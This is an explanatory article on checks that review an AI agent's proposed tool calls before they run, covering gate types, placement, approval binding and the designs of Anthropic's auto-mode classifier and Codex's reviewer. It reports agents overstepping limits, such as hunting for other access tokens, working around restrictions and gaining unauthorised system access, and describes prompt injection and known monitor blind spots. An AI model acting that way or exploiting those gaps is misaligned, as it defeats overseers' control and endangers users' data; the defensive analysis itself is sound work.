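# Checks before an AI agent acts: safety, policy and data-loss gates

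## What a check before execution is

A check before execution examines an action that an AI agent has proposed and returns a verdict before the action runs. Each such check is called a gate. The gates that an action must pass, together with the rule that combines their verdicts, make up a guardrail stack. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output causes actions outside the conversation. A tool is an ordinary software function, such as one that searches a database, runs a command, sends an email or issues a refund. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of agent security by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something.

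### The agent loop

The model inside an agent does not carry out actions itself. It produces output in a fixed format, and the software around it, called the harness, acts on that output. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own".

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with a description of each tool and the arguments it takes.
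2. The model returns either a final answer or one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The harness reads the tool call and runs the operation.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The loop repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call in it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows a real call from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model returns a call to a tool named `shell`. The call's arguments are the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command and appends the file's text to the conversation for the model to use in its next step. An agent may make hundreds of such calls before it answers the user.

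A gate acts between steps 2 and 3, when the tool call exists only as data. The model has settled every argument, so software can read exactly what would happen if the tool ran. A tool call in this state is a proposed action. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which studies agents that leak private data through their tool calls, puts its defence at this point. If the gate allows the action, the harness runs it as usual. If the gate blocks it, the model can receive a notice in place of the result and try something else.

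The harness can check a call before execution only if it runs the tool itself. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, so only Anthropic could put a gate in front of those calls. It normally reports a search to the application after the search has finished.

The oldest gate is a person who clicks "approve". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic worries that people who approve nearly everything stop reading what they approve, which is partly why it built auto mode, where a model handles the approvals.

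### Why an agent proposes a harmful action

Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would allow to get it. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking. Such actions are hard to spot because they look like ordinary problem-solving. They also occur outside coding. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

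An agent can also misjudge how far an action's effects reach. For example, it may mistake a shared resource for a test copy and delete it.

Prompt injection is the third reason. An attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched. An attacker's email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the victim clicking on anything.

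The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. One example from Anthropic's alignment researchers is a model that protects another model against its user's instructions. When Anthropic described auto mode, it said that it did not see this cause in practice. In July 2026, however, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment failures. The models appear to have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A fuller investigation by Anthropic in September found the same two tendencies, with varying severity. Neither is quite a goal of the model's own. Recklessness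 in pursuit of an assigned task falls somewhere between misalignment and overeager behaviour, and those categories are less distinct than the list suggests.

A gate does not need to determine why an agent attempted a harmful action. Deleting the wrong database does the same damage whether the agent was careless or hijacked, and blocking the call prevents that damage. This is much of the appeal of checking actions. For instance, the check in *The Claws in Plain Sight* does not depend on the model detecting a suspect instruction or reporting its reasoning faithfully.

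### Three questions about one email

There is more than one way for an action to be wrong. Among the things that existing checks on agent output look for, Kim and colleagues list agreement with the user's intent, compliance with the policies of a particular field, and protection of private data. Each corresponds to a kind of gate:

- A semantic gate uses a model to judge what the action would do and whether the user wanted it. Its question is whether the action is safe and wanted.
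- A policy gate tests the action against an organisation's written rules. Its question is whether the rules allow it.
- A data gate tests what data the action would send, to whom and for what purpose. Its question is whether that use of the data is proper.

In a hypothetical case, a claims handler at an insurance company tells an agent, "Let Ms Ortega know that we've turned down her claim." The agent proposes a call to `send_email` with Ms Ortega's address, a courteous letter and an attachment called `claim_4471.pdf`.

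The call is safe and wanted on any ordinary reading, because the handler asked for this letter and it is going to the right person. But the company's manual requires a supervisor to sign off every refusal, and no supervisor has seen this one. Neither the handler's request nor the email would reveal the rule or the missing signature. Suppose the supervisor does sign, but the attachment is the whole claim file, including a medical report on the other driver. Finding that out requires looking inside the attachment. Finally, suppose the supervisor has signed and the medical report has been removed, but the handler asked only for a draft. The email now raises no policy or data problem, but it still should not be sent.

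Safety, policy and data-loss gates can give different answers about the same action because they rely on different evidence. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, includes a guardrail model that receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and a candidate action. The model can judge from these whether an action is unsafe or unrelated to the task, but it does not receive a company manual. A policy gate has only the manual, and *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agents' permissions, acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from the policy. A data gate needs information about where data came from and what its holder may do with it, and the text of an email rarely shows either.

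A single piece of software can serve as more than one of the three kinds of gate. The model behind auto mode weighs the user's intent and also applies a rule against sending internal data outside. It can apply that rule only because its configuration lists the servers and code repositories that count as internal. Merging the gates saves some computation, but someone still has to supply the evidence each gate needs.

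### Filters, permissions and reviews

Developers had other safeguards before they had gates, and most systems still use them. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) sorts the controls available for agents into monitoring tools, gateways that check tool traffic, guardrails that screen content, and access control. Some of these products act as gates. The older safeguards differ from gates in what they check and when.

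A text filter checks a model's input or output for harmful content. This covers nearly everything a chatbot does, since it produces only text. An agent's actions, however, can differ from its text. *Mind the GAP* (2026) looked for cases where a model refused a harmful request in words but made the forbidden tool call in the same interaction. When the instructions encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made the forbidden call in 211 of the 266 interactions in which it refused, or 79%. Safety instructions made this less common in the models tested but did not eliminate it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare how models respond in chat with how they act when they have tools. In the worst cases, the two differed for 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. Both papers measured models' own refusals, not a commercial filter, but their results suggest that a filter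 that checks only the text would pass a refusal even when the model also made the forbidden tool call.

Permissions fixed in advance determine what the agent can reach. An administrator may give it the email tool and withhold the payments tool, or confine its commands to certain folders. These limits are predictable and need few resources, and text in a web page cannot override them. However, they do not distinguish between uses of the same tool. An agent with permission to send email can send the letter to Ms Ortega in every version of the story above, including the one with the medical report. A gate examines the specific email, its arguments and the point in the task. The difference is one of degree, because Kim and colleagues describe access policies that range from static rules to ones that adapt to the user's task, and an adaptive policy applied to each call is already a policy gate.

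A reviewer who reads a whole session after it ends can notice a pattern spread over many individually harmless steps, which a gate that checks one action at a time may well miss. But by then it is too late to stop an action such as sending an email. Before the July incidents, Anthropic generally examined outside evaluators' runs by automated review of a sample of transcripts after the runs ended. Anthropic later deployed a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to detect attempts to break out of a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which checks the requests that an agent's programs make to the operating system, makes the same distinction between a check that prevents a denied operation from taking effect and a system that observes events and can only react to them.

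### The reference monitor

The idea is much older than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. His panel was most concerned about malicious users who already had legitimate access. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run every time (security engineers now call this complete mediation), and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson faulted a Honeywell operating system partly because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test in full.

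Much like Anderson's malicious user, an agent has valid access and an open-ended ability to make requests, and both *Agenra* and *The Claws in Plain Sight* call their checks reference monitors. A reference monitor must be small enough to test exhaustively. A policy gate built from a few dozen explicit rules might meet this requirement, but a semantic gate contains a language model, which nobody can test exhaustively, so its reliability has to be estimated from samples.

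### Counting a gate's mistakes

A gate can make two kinds of mistake, and each has its own rate.

Miss rate = (actions the gate ought to block but lets through) ÷ (all actions the gate ought to block)

False-block rate = (permitted actions the gate blocks) ÷ (all permitted actions)

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 should not run. The gate stops 17 of the 20 and lets 3 through, so its miss rate is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. It also stops 49 of the 980 permitted actions, so its false-block rate is 49 ÷ 980, or 5%. Many papers call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate.

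Only 17 of the gate's 66 blocks were correct. Harmful proposals are rare in this example, so even a modest false-block rate means that most of the blocks a user sees are mistakes. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a gate that never blocked anything would be right 98% of the time. Neither the false-block rate nor the miss rate means much alone, since a gate can get a miss rate of zero by blocking every action.

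Both rates also depend on who decides which actions the gate should block. If the gate lets the letter to Ms Ortega go out with the medical report attached, a test of user intent counts that as correct, while a test of data handling counts it as a miss.

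## Where the check sits and which actions reach it

Tests send every action through the gate, so the miss rate they measure describes only actions that reach it. In a working system, some actions may take a route that has no gate. If a gate with a miss rate of 15% receives only half of an agent's harmful actions, 57.5% of the harmful actions run: the half that never reached the gate, plus 15% of the other half. The share that runs therefore depends on the gate's position as well as its accuracy. The position also determines what information the gate can use.

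### Enforcement and decision points

Every gate produces a verdict on an action and then applies it, often using a separate program for each job. The decision point is the component that produces the verdict, and the enforcement point is the place where software can stop the action. An organisation can run one decision point for many agents, but a verdict has no effect unless an enforcement point on the action's route applies it.

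Agent Gateway, a network service that carries traffic to and from AI agents on Google's cloud, uses this division. According to Google Cloud, the gateway is the enforcement point and a separate policy engine is the decision point. In the engine, a language model compares each proposed call with the user's request and with rules that the company has written in plain English. If the insurance company ran its claims agent behind this gateway, the letter to Ms Ortega would go through four steps:

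1. Identification: the agent's request to its model carries a token that shows which agent sent it.
2. Interception: the model replies with a proposed call to `send_email`, and the gateway holds the reply before the agent receives it. The gateway uses the token to look up the rules for this agent. It sends the rules, the proposed call and the conversation history to the policy engine.
3. Evaluation: the engine returns a verdict of allow or deny. It also takes into account the user's latest prompt and the list of tools available to the agent.
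4. Enforcement: if the verdict is allow, the reply continues to the agent unchanged. If it is deny, a denial message with a reason replaces the proposed call.

A denied call never reaches the harness, so it does not run. Developers do not have to rewrite the agent, but the engine must be able to read the model's reply. Google supports the formats of several model providers, and an administrator must configure the gateway for each model interface the agents use. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* that the feature was still in preview in November and that the engine did not evaluate streamed replies, which arrive piece by piece.

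The gateway can intercept an action a second time, when the agent contacts an outside tool. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the gateway first confirms that an access policy lets this agent reach this destination, and refuses the connection if no policy does. It then looks for the destination in a register of approved tools before running any checks on the content of the request. Access rules can depend on details inside a request, such as the name of the tool, only if the traffic uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

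### What a gate can read from each position

An enforcement point can sit in a network gateway, in the harness, in a library that developers add inside the agent's own process, or in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The table draws on comparisons of these positions by Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, and by Toyoda and colleagues.

| Position | What the gate can read | Which actions reach it |
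|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | Full arguments of a tool call; the user's request only if the agent passes it on | Traffic routed through the gateway |
| Harness | Tool name, arguments and session so far | Calls that the harness dispatches |
| Inside the agent process | Potentially anything the program holds, including the user's request and the conversation | Calls made through code that developers have connected to the gate |
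| Operating-system kernel | File paths, network addresses and the history of running programs | Most operations on the machine, wherever the control has a hook |

For the letter to Ms Ortega, a gateway could read the recipient, the text and the attachment's name. It could check whether the handler had asked for a letter or just a draft only if the agent had sent the handler's request along with the call. Errico therefore recommends sending the original request to the gateway at the start of each session.

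According to Errico, a check inside the agent process has access to the most information, because code there can read the conversation, the agent's memory and sometimes the model's reasoning. The engine that Toyoda and colleagues tested in this position could inspect the values of the arguments but not the tool's name or the session. The two accounts are compatible, since a policy engine can use only what the surrounding program passes to it. Because the gate shares a process with the agent's code, a bug or a careless change can let a tool call skip it. A gateway largely avoids this weakness.

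A program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or sends data over a network. A gate in the kernel can stop a system call from any program, so this position is the hardest to avoid. But a system call reveals little about the purpose of an action. Sending the letter to Ms Ortega would look like a program connecting to a mail server and writing some bytes, which encryption would probably make unreadable. It would look much the same with the medical report attached. Errico concludes that a kernel control can enforce fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on opening a certain file, but cannot by itself judge whether an action suits the user's request.

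Ordinary computers have the same division of labour. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of a web browser. The kernel restricts which files the browser may write, and the browser decides which cookies to send to each website. Each layer enforces the rules it has the information to enforce. The paper argues that agents lack such layers because they turn a very general instruction directly into low-level actions.

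Two recent systems try to make the kernel enforce rules that depend on what an action means. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first examines the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. It finds 1,127 rules that an agent could be seen to follow or break from its commands, files or network traffic. Only 26.4% of these name every command and path involved. A kernel can't enforce a rule such as "run the full test suite before committing" until someone works out which command runs the tests.

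ActPlane has the agent write the rules, since it has usually read the project already. The agent writes a precise rule, such as one that kills any attempt to commit code unless the test command has finished successfully, and the kernel enforces it. This added 1.9% to the running time of agent tasks and up to 8.4% to a much heavier job, building an operating-system kernel. The rules the agent writes guard against its own mistakes, and Zheng and colleagues do not claim that they would hold against a hostile agent. Only rules that an administrator loads before the agent starts carry a safety guarantee, and the agent cannot loosen them.

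*AgentKernel* (2026) first runs a semantic check that examines the tool call and lists the system operations it should need. The system installs this list in the kernel before the tool starts, so the kernel restricts a tool that passes the check and then tries something else.

Each of these positions requires the organisation to control the network, the agent's code or the machine. A company that uses an agent hosted by another firm often controls none of the three, so it depends on the vendor to provide a place where its own checks can run.

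### Complete mediation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave Anderson's requirement of complete mediation its usual wording: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They called this principle the main foundation of a protection system. It applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. They warned that their eight design principles, including this one, were not absolute rules, but said a violation was a sign that the design needed careful review.

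It is hard to show that an agent's gate meets this standard, because the gate's own log lists only the actions that reached it. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope, presented in November 2026, to compare that log with an independent record. They listed 15 routes by which a model's output can lead to an effect. They defined eight arrangements of controls, from no control to a control in the kernel, and worked out on paper which routes each arrangement would check. Then they ran all eight, with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as the main gateway and ActPlane as the kernel control.

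For every arrangement, each run put the same 15 test actions through a real harness, with no language model involved. Before each run, the control had to refuse one action that its policy forbade. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would look like one that missed everything. During the run, the control recorded its decisions while a separate sensor recorded kernel activity.

guardscope then matched the two records and sorted the actions into three main outcomes. An action counts as checked if it has a decision record. It counts as bypassed if it took effect without one, and as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network block, stopped it. When a control reported a denial, guardscope also confirmed that the kernel record held no trace of the action. A denial that failed to stop anything would therefore be visible.

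On paper, the simplest gateway reliably checks one of the 15 routes, the harness's built-in permissions check five, and a control in the kernel checks 13. The gateway and the harness have the tool call's arguments, but the kernel has only a file path or an address, with nothing to identify the tool or session it belongs to. No single position offered both broad coverage and enough detail to judge what an action meant. Combining a gateway with the harness's own controls gave more information about tool calls but left eight of the 15 test actions unchecked. Toyoda and colleagues recommend pairing a control in the harness with one in the kernel. Most of the existing products they classified are in positions with narrow coverage.

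A kernel control could check at most 13 of the 15 test actions. ActPlane checked only seven in the test run, because a kernel control covers an operation only if its developers have attached a hook to it. None of the seven was a tool call, the kind of action the harness controls did check, so the two positions complement each other.

The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the findings for the other 11 rest on the paper analysis. The authors drew up the list of routes in discussion with two AI models, and it may well be incomplete. guardscope measures whether an action reached a gate, so a checked action may still have been judged wrongly because of a bad policy or a mistake by the gate.

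### Tying an approval to one action

Even a gate on every route can fail if the action that runs differs from the one it approved. An approval for "send an email" would cover any email. An approval for one exact string of text would be too narrow, because an agent can write the same action in many ways, and trivial differences would change the gate's decision.

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, deals with both problems by converting each proposal to a canonical form, a standard way of writing an action, before any policy applies to it. The form records who is acting, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, how far the effects could spread, and the context. It leaves out the model's reasoning and explanations. For example, an agent might ask in words to deploy the payments service to production. It might instead call a tool named `deploy`, or ask to `release` the service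 with differently named arguments. All three produce the same canonical action, and therefore the same verdict. The process can be written as follows:

A = Canon(I)

h = H(A)

verdict = Eval(A, P, S)

I is the agent's proposal and A is its canonical form. H is a hash function, which turns A into a short fingerprint h that would almost certainly change if any part of A changed. P is the policy in force, and S is the relevant state of the system, such as how much of a budget remains. The verdict is permit, defer or deny, and the same three inputs always give the same verdict.

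If the verdict is permit, Faramesh issues a signed permit that contains the fingerprint h. The executor, the software that performs the action, refuses any request without a permit for that exact fingerprint. A permit for the letter to Ms Ortega therefore does not allow a letter to anyone else. Permits can expire, after which the action needs a new evaluation. An operator can also revoke a permit before it is used.

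Human approval goes through the same process. When a rule requires a supervisor's signature, the verdict is defer and the action waits. Once given, the signature becomes part of S, and Faramesh evaluates the action again before deciding whether to release the email, so a policy that changed in the meantime still applies.

In Fatmi's tests on a single laptop-class computer, the whole decision took a median of 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% of decisions took less than 9.61 milliseconds. When 64 workers submitted one million copies of the same action, the action never ran more than once. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly without a permit failed. Fatmi built the executors in these tests to require permits. Faramesh assumes that every executor requires them and that no action can bypass its check, so complete mediation remains a problem.

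If the canonical form discards a difference that matters, an approval for one action also permits another. In one of Fatmi's examples, two emails differ by a stray space at the end of the message, and the canonical form removes it. Removing it is harmless in an email, but a space at the start of a line of Python can change what the code does.

Approval by a person also requires the description on the screen to match the action. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a web browser. In one of its cases, a button labelled "Save draft" actually sends a money transfer, so an approval prompt based on the label would mislead the user. The paper's system reads the recipient and amount from the form that the browser is about to submit, and shows them in a part of the browser that the web page cannot alter. When the request leaves the browser,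 the system reads both values again and cancels the action if either has changed, ignoring differences in spacing or capital letters.

Across 24 test scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without this protection, depending on the model, and never succeeded with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. A program stood in for the user in these tests. In practice, the result depends on someone reading the card, and people who approve nearly every prompt may not read it. Irshad and colleagues left systematic testing of pages that change after approval for future work.

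### Changes after the check

A fingerprint of the arguments does not cover everything the arguments refer to. The call to `send_email` names an attachment, `claim_4471.pdf`. Suppose the gate approves the call while the file contains only the refusal letter, and a colleague then saves the whole claim file under the same name. The arguments and their fingerprint have not changed, but the email now includes the other driver's medical report. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated a version of it when they advised scepticism towards systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. They wrote that if someone's authority changes, the system must update every remembered result.

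The problem occurs even when nobody is attacking the agent, because an agent may check something and act on it several steps later. *Mind the Gap: Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use Vulnerabilities in LLM-Enabled Agents* (2025) introduces a set of 66 tasks for studying it. One of the paper's remedies rewrites the user's request so that the agent either acts in a single step or confirms the current state immediately before acting. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that combining this remedy with a monitor for state changes and a method of fusing tools reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. The agent can still ignore the rewritten request, whereas an executor can refuse to run a call whose approval is out of date.

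Faramesh includes a fingerprint of S in each permit and rejects the permit if the state no longer matches. This would catch the altered attachment only if S included the file's contents. A broader S catches more changes, but it also cancels more approvals over changes that do not matter. *Matoi* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an approval can cover a defined range of states. Before the action runs, the system confirms the action, its target, the agent's current authority and the approval's expiry date. It does not proceed automatically if evidence that the approval depended on is missing.

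The last check should happen at the same moment as the action, so that nothing can change between them. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes how this can work when the system that holds the data also does the checking. That system recomputes the action's canonical form instead of relying on the earlier version. It then compares the state, uses up the approval and accepts the action in one indivisible operation. The agent therefore cannot use the approval twice, even by submitting the same request through a different interface.

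An organisation can rarely control when someone else's service carries out a request. In a trial with the code-hosting site GitHub, Matoi could check an approval just before sending a request, but it could not control when GitHub acted on it. Revoking the approval after the request was sent did not cancel the request. If the connection fails before a reply arrives, the sender does not know whether the action happened. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* treats this as an uncertain outcome, distinct from a denial, and requires the sender to find out what happened before trying again. An agent that assumed the request had failed and sent a new one could pay the same refund twice.

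## How a model judges whether an action is safe

A semantic gate is usually a general language model with a special prompt. It receives a proposed action, part of the session's history and a set of criteria, and returns a verdict. Its designers have to choose which actions it reviews, how much of the session it can read, and which criterion takes precedence when two conflict. Anthropic has published most of these choices for auto mode, in which a model handles Claude Code's approvals. Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans in August, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic has since made it the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

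### Which actions reach the model

Running a model on every call would slow the agent down for little benefit, because most calls only read files or make edits that are easy to undo. Anthropic therefore sorts calls into three tiers and sends only the last one to the classifier:

1. Calls that match a fixed rule. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run at once. So do calls that match a rule the user has written, for example one that always allows `npm test`, a command that runs a project's tests.
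2. Edits to files inside the project folder. A developer can review and reverse these with version control, software that records every change to a project.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools, file operations beyond the project folder, and the launch of subagents, which are further agents that take on part of the work.

In the first tier, auto mode suspends users' broad allow rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. For example, some users allow any command that begins with `python` to save themselves clicks, but a Python program can do almost anything. Anthropic admits that its list of broad rules is bound to be incomplete. Narrow rules stay in force, and Anthropic warns that even these can let through a destructive argument that the rule's author did not anticipate. Cautious users can change a setting to send nearly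 every shell command to the classifier, which adds a delay each time.

Codex instead reviews only actions that need to go beyond its sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. For those actions, the agent requests approval, and a feature called Auto-review sends the request to a second model instead of to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the possible triggers: a command that needs wider permissions, a blocked network connection, an edit outside the permitted folders, an outside tool that requires approval, or a visit to a new website. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the proportions with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer.

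The sandbox has an advantage over auto mode's tiers because it limits what a command can do, whatever the command looks like. But the reviewer may never see actions that cause damage inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could act there without Auto-review checking it. In auto mode, by contrast, a shell command that discards work in the project folder normally does reach the classifier.

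Google's policy engine has no such tiers. Google Cloud says the engine examines each tool call the agent's model proposes, so a harmless lookup gets the same check as a refund.

### Block rules, exceptions and consent

The prompt for auto mode's classifier is a fixed template with three slots that an organisation can fill in. The template explains how to work out what an action does, how to interpret what the user has authorised, and in what order to apply the tests. The slots hold ordinary prose descriptions of the trusted environment, the kinds of action to block, and the exceptions. Anthropic advises customers to write these "the way you would describe your infrastructure to a new engineer".

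Before applying any rule, the classifier has to establish what the action would do. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, very little can be learned from the command itself, so the template requires the classifier to evaluate the program. The classifier also treats joined commands as one action and, if a script assembles a command from pieces, evaluates the assembled command.

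In March 2026 the template had more than twenty default block rules, including rules against destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security, trusting things without reason, and interfering with other people's work. The list is now much longer. Anthropic also blocks the agent from merging a code change that no human has approved, disabling a test that guards a security feature, and sending keystrokes to its own interface to change its own permissions.

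The March procedure checked an action against the block rules, then the exceptions, then the user's intent. During 2026, Anthropic added a category of block that nothing can override. The tests now rank as follows:

1. Hard denials block the action whatever the user has said. The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets outside the trusted environment. A user who really wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
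2. Soft denials block other dangerous actions, such as production deployments, unless an exception or the user's stated intent clears them.
3. Exceptions clear actions that match a soft denial but are harmless, such as installing software packages that the project already lists.
4. Explicit user intent clears any remaining soft denial, provided that the user described the exact action.

Individual developers can add their own exceptions, and an exception overrides a soft denial, so a developer can cancel a soft denial that the company wrote. For anything that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in Claude Code's ordinary permission system. That rule blocks the action before it reaches the classifier.

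The test of user intent is the main defence against overeager actions, because these actions nearly always relate to something the user wants. The classifier therefore has to decide whether the user authorised the action itself. Anthropic instructs it to treat everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but the agent had picked the job, which might have belonged to someone else. The classifier also treats "can we fix this?" as a question that doesn't authorise any action.

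Permission has to be specific. A force-push, for example, is a command that overwrites a project's shared history and can erase colleagues' work. Anthropic says that "you can force-push" does not clear the block on a force-push, because the user also has to identify the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user grants a standing approval. A prohibition lasts until the user lifts it. If the user says "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments even if the agent believes the review has happened. But the classifier finds the prohibition by rereading the conversation at each check, so it can no longer enforce the prohibition if the harness shortens a long conversation and drops the message.

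Other judges use different criteria. OpenAI (2026), describing its own use of Codex, explains that Codex's reviewer can approve an action because the risk is low, or approve a high-risk action because the user has authorised it clearly enough. *OSGuard* defines an unsafe action as one with a consequential side effect beyond what the task requires. Its examples include acting on the wrong target and using an unnecessarily broad operation. *OSGuard* labels off-task actions "unrelated" if they are harmless and "unsafe" if they meet its definition of unsafe.

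A task can require an action that the user hasn't authorised. Suppose an agent cannot finish a task without a password, and it finds a colleague's password in a configuration file. Using that password may be necessary for the task, so a judge that checks only for necessity might allow it. Checking for authorisation would give the judge no grounds to allow it, since the user never mentioned the colleague's password.

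### A fast check and a slow one

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers makes fewer of the mistakes that annoy users, but the reasoning takes time and costs money. Auto mode runs the classifier in two stages so that it doesn't have to reason on every call. In the fast stage, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token (the smallest unit of text a model produces) that means yes or no. If it clears the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final.

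The two prompts are identical except for the last instruction, so the system can reuse nearly all of the fast stage's computation on the transcript.

An action is blocked only if both stages object to it, which determines how their errors combine. Let m₁ be the share of harmful actions that the fast stage clears, and m₂ the share of the remaining harmful actions that the reasoning stage clears. Let f₁ be the share of permitted actions that the fast stage flags, and f₂ the share of those that the reasoning stage goes on to block. Then:

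Miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

False-block rate = f₁ × f₂

The reasoning stage can lower the false-block rate but not the miss rate, because it reviews only the actions that the fast stage flags. If, hypothetically, the fast stage misses 2% of harmful actions and the reasoning stage wrongly clears 10% of the rest, the combined miss rate is 11.8%. Anthropic therefore made the fast stage flag actions readily, since the reasoning stage can correct a false alarm but any harmful action that the fast stage clears will run.

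Codex's reviewer has no comparable fast stage, because the sandbox already keeps most actions from reaching it. At its release, the reviewer was a GPT-5.4 model set to low reasoning effort. Trębacz and colleagues report that more capable models were better at spotting risk and at working out what the user wanted.

### What the judge may read

More context can help a judge understand an action, but it can also mislead the judge. The main designs differ widely in what context they include.

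| Judge | What it reads | What the design leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | User messages, tool calls that do more than look something up, the project's instruction file, selected facts from the harness | The agent's prose and the results of its tool calls |
| Codex Auto-review | User messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, the exact request | The agent's hidden reasoning |
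| Google's policy engine | The user's prompt, chat history, the list of tools, the company's rules, the proposed call | Rules written for tools other than the one in the proposed call |
| *OSGuard* | The user's instruction, a screenshot, a structured description of the screen, the proposed action | Any statement of purpose from the model that proposed the action |

Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. An agent that has wrongly concluded that a database is only a test copy will state this in its prose, and a classifier that reads it may accept the claim. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls because prompt injection enters through them, and the classifier cannot follow an attacker's instructions if it never reads them.

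Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the agent's messages or the tool results, which are left out of its input. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to. The classifier does not see the file, but it sees passwords going to an address that the user never mentioned, which is enough reason to block the action. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. When it saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it let the fewest harmful actions through but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

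As a result, the classifier often cannot tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never used that name, the agent may have found it in a list of the user's own jobs or made it up. The same problem arises with a command such as `rm -rf "$VAR"`, which deletes whatever folder the variable `VAR` refers to. If the part of the conversation the classifier sees doesn't show the variable being set, Anthropic has the classifier block the command. The agent can then retry with the folder's actual name, which the classifier can judge.

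Anthropic has since restored some of the classifier's context, but through channels that the harness controls. Before running a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether the project contains any and passes the result to the classifier. Auto mode also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public. The harness gathers these specific facts, so they carry much less risk than a page of text that an attacker may have written.

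The separation is not complete, because the classifier reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of instructions that is often in the project folder and that someone else may have written. Anthropic does not load auto mode's settings from files inside a project, because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself exceptions, but text in `CLAUDE.md` can still reach the classifier. The agent, unlike the classifier, also reads tool results, so Anthropic separately scans them for injected instructions and adds a warning when it finds any.

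When an agent gives work to a subagent, its instruction appears in the subagent's transcript where the user's message would normally be, so anything the agent asked for would look to the classifier as if the user had authorised it. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the transcript still shows that the agent chose it, and reviews the subagent's work when it finishes.

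OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, lets its reviewer read tool results, and in rare cases the reviewer runs its own read-only checks to fill a gap. It could therefore find out that job abc123 came from a list of the user's jobs. In *Add guardian approval MVP*, an early version of the reviewer's code from 2026, the reviewer worked in a sandbox where it could not write files. It ignored the user's own command rules, because these might have silently approved its commands or influenced its review. The code also shortened long transcript entries and marked each cut, so the reviewer could tell that something was missing but not what it was.

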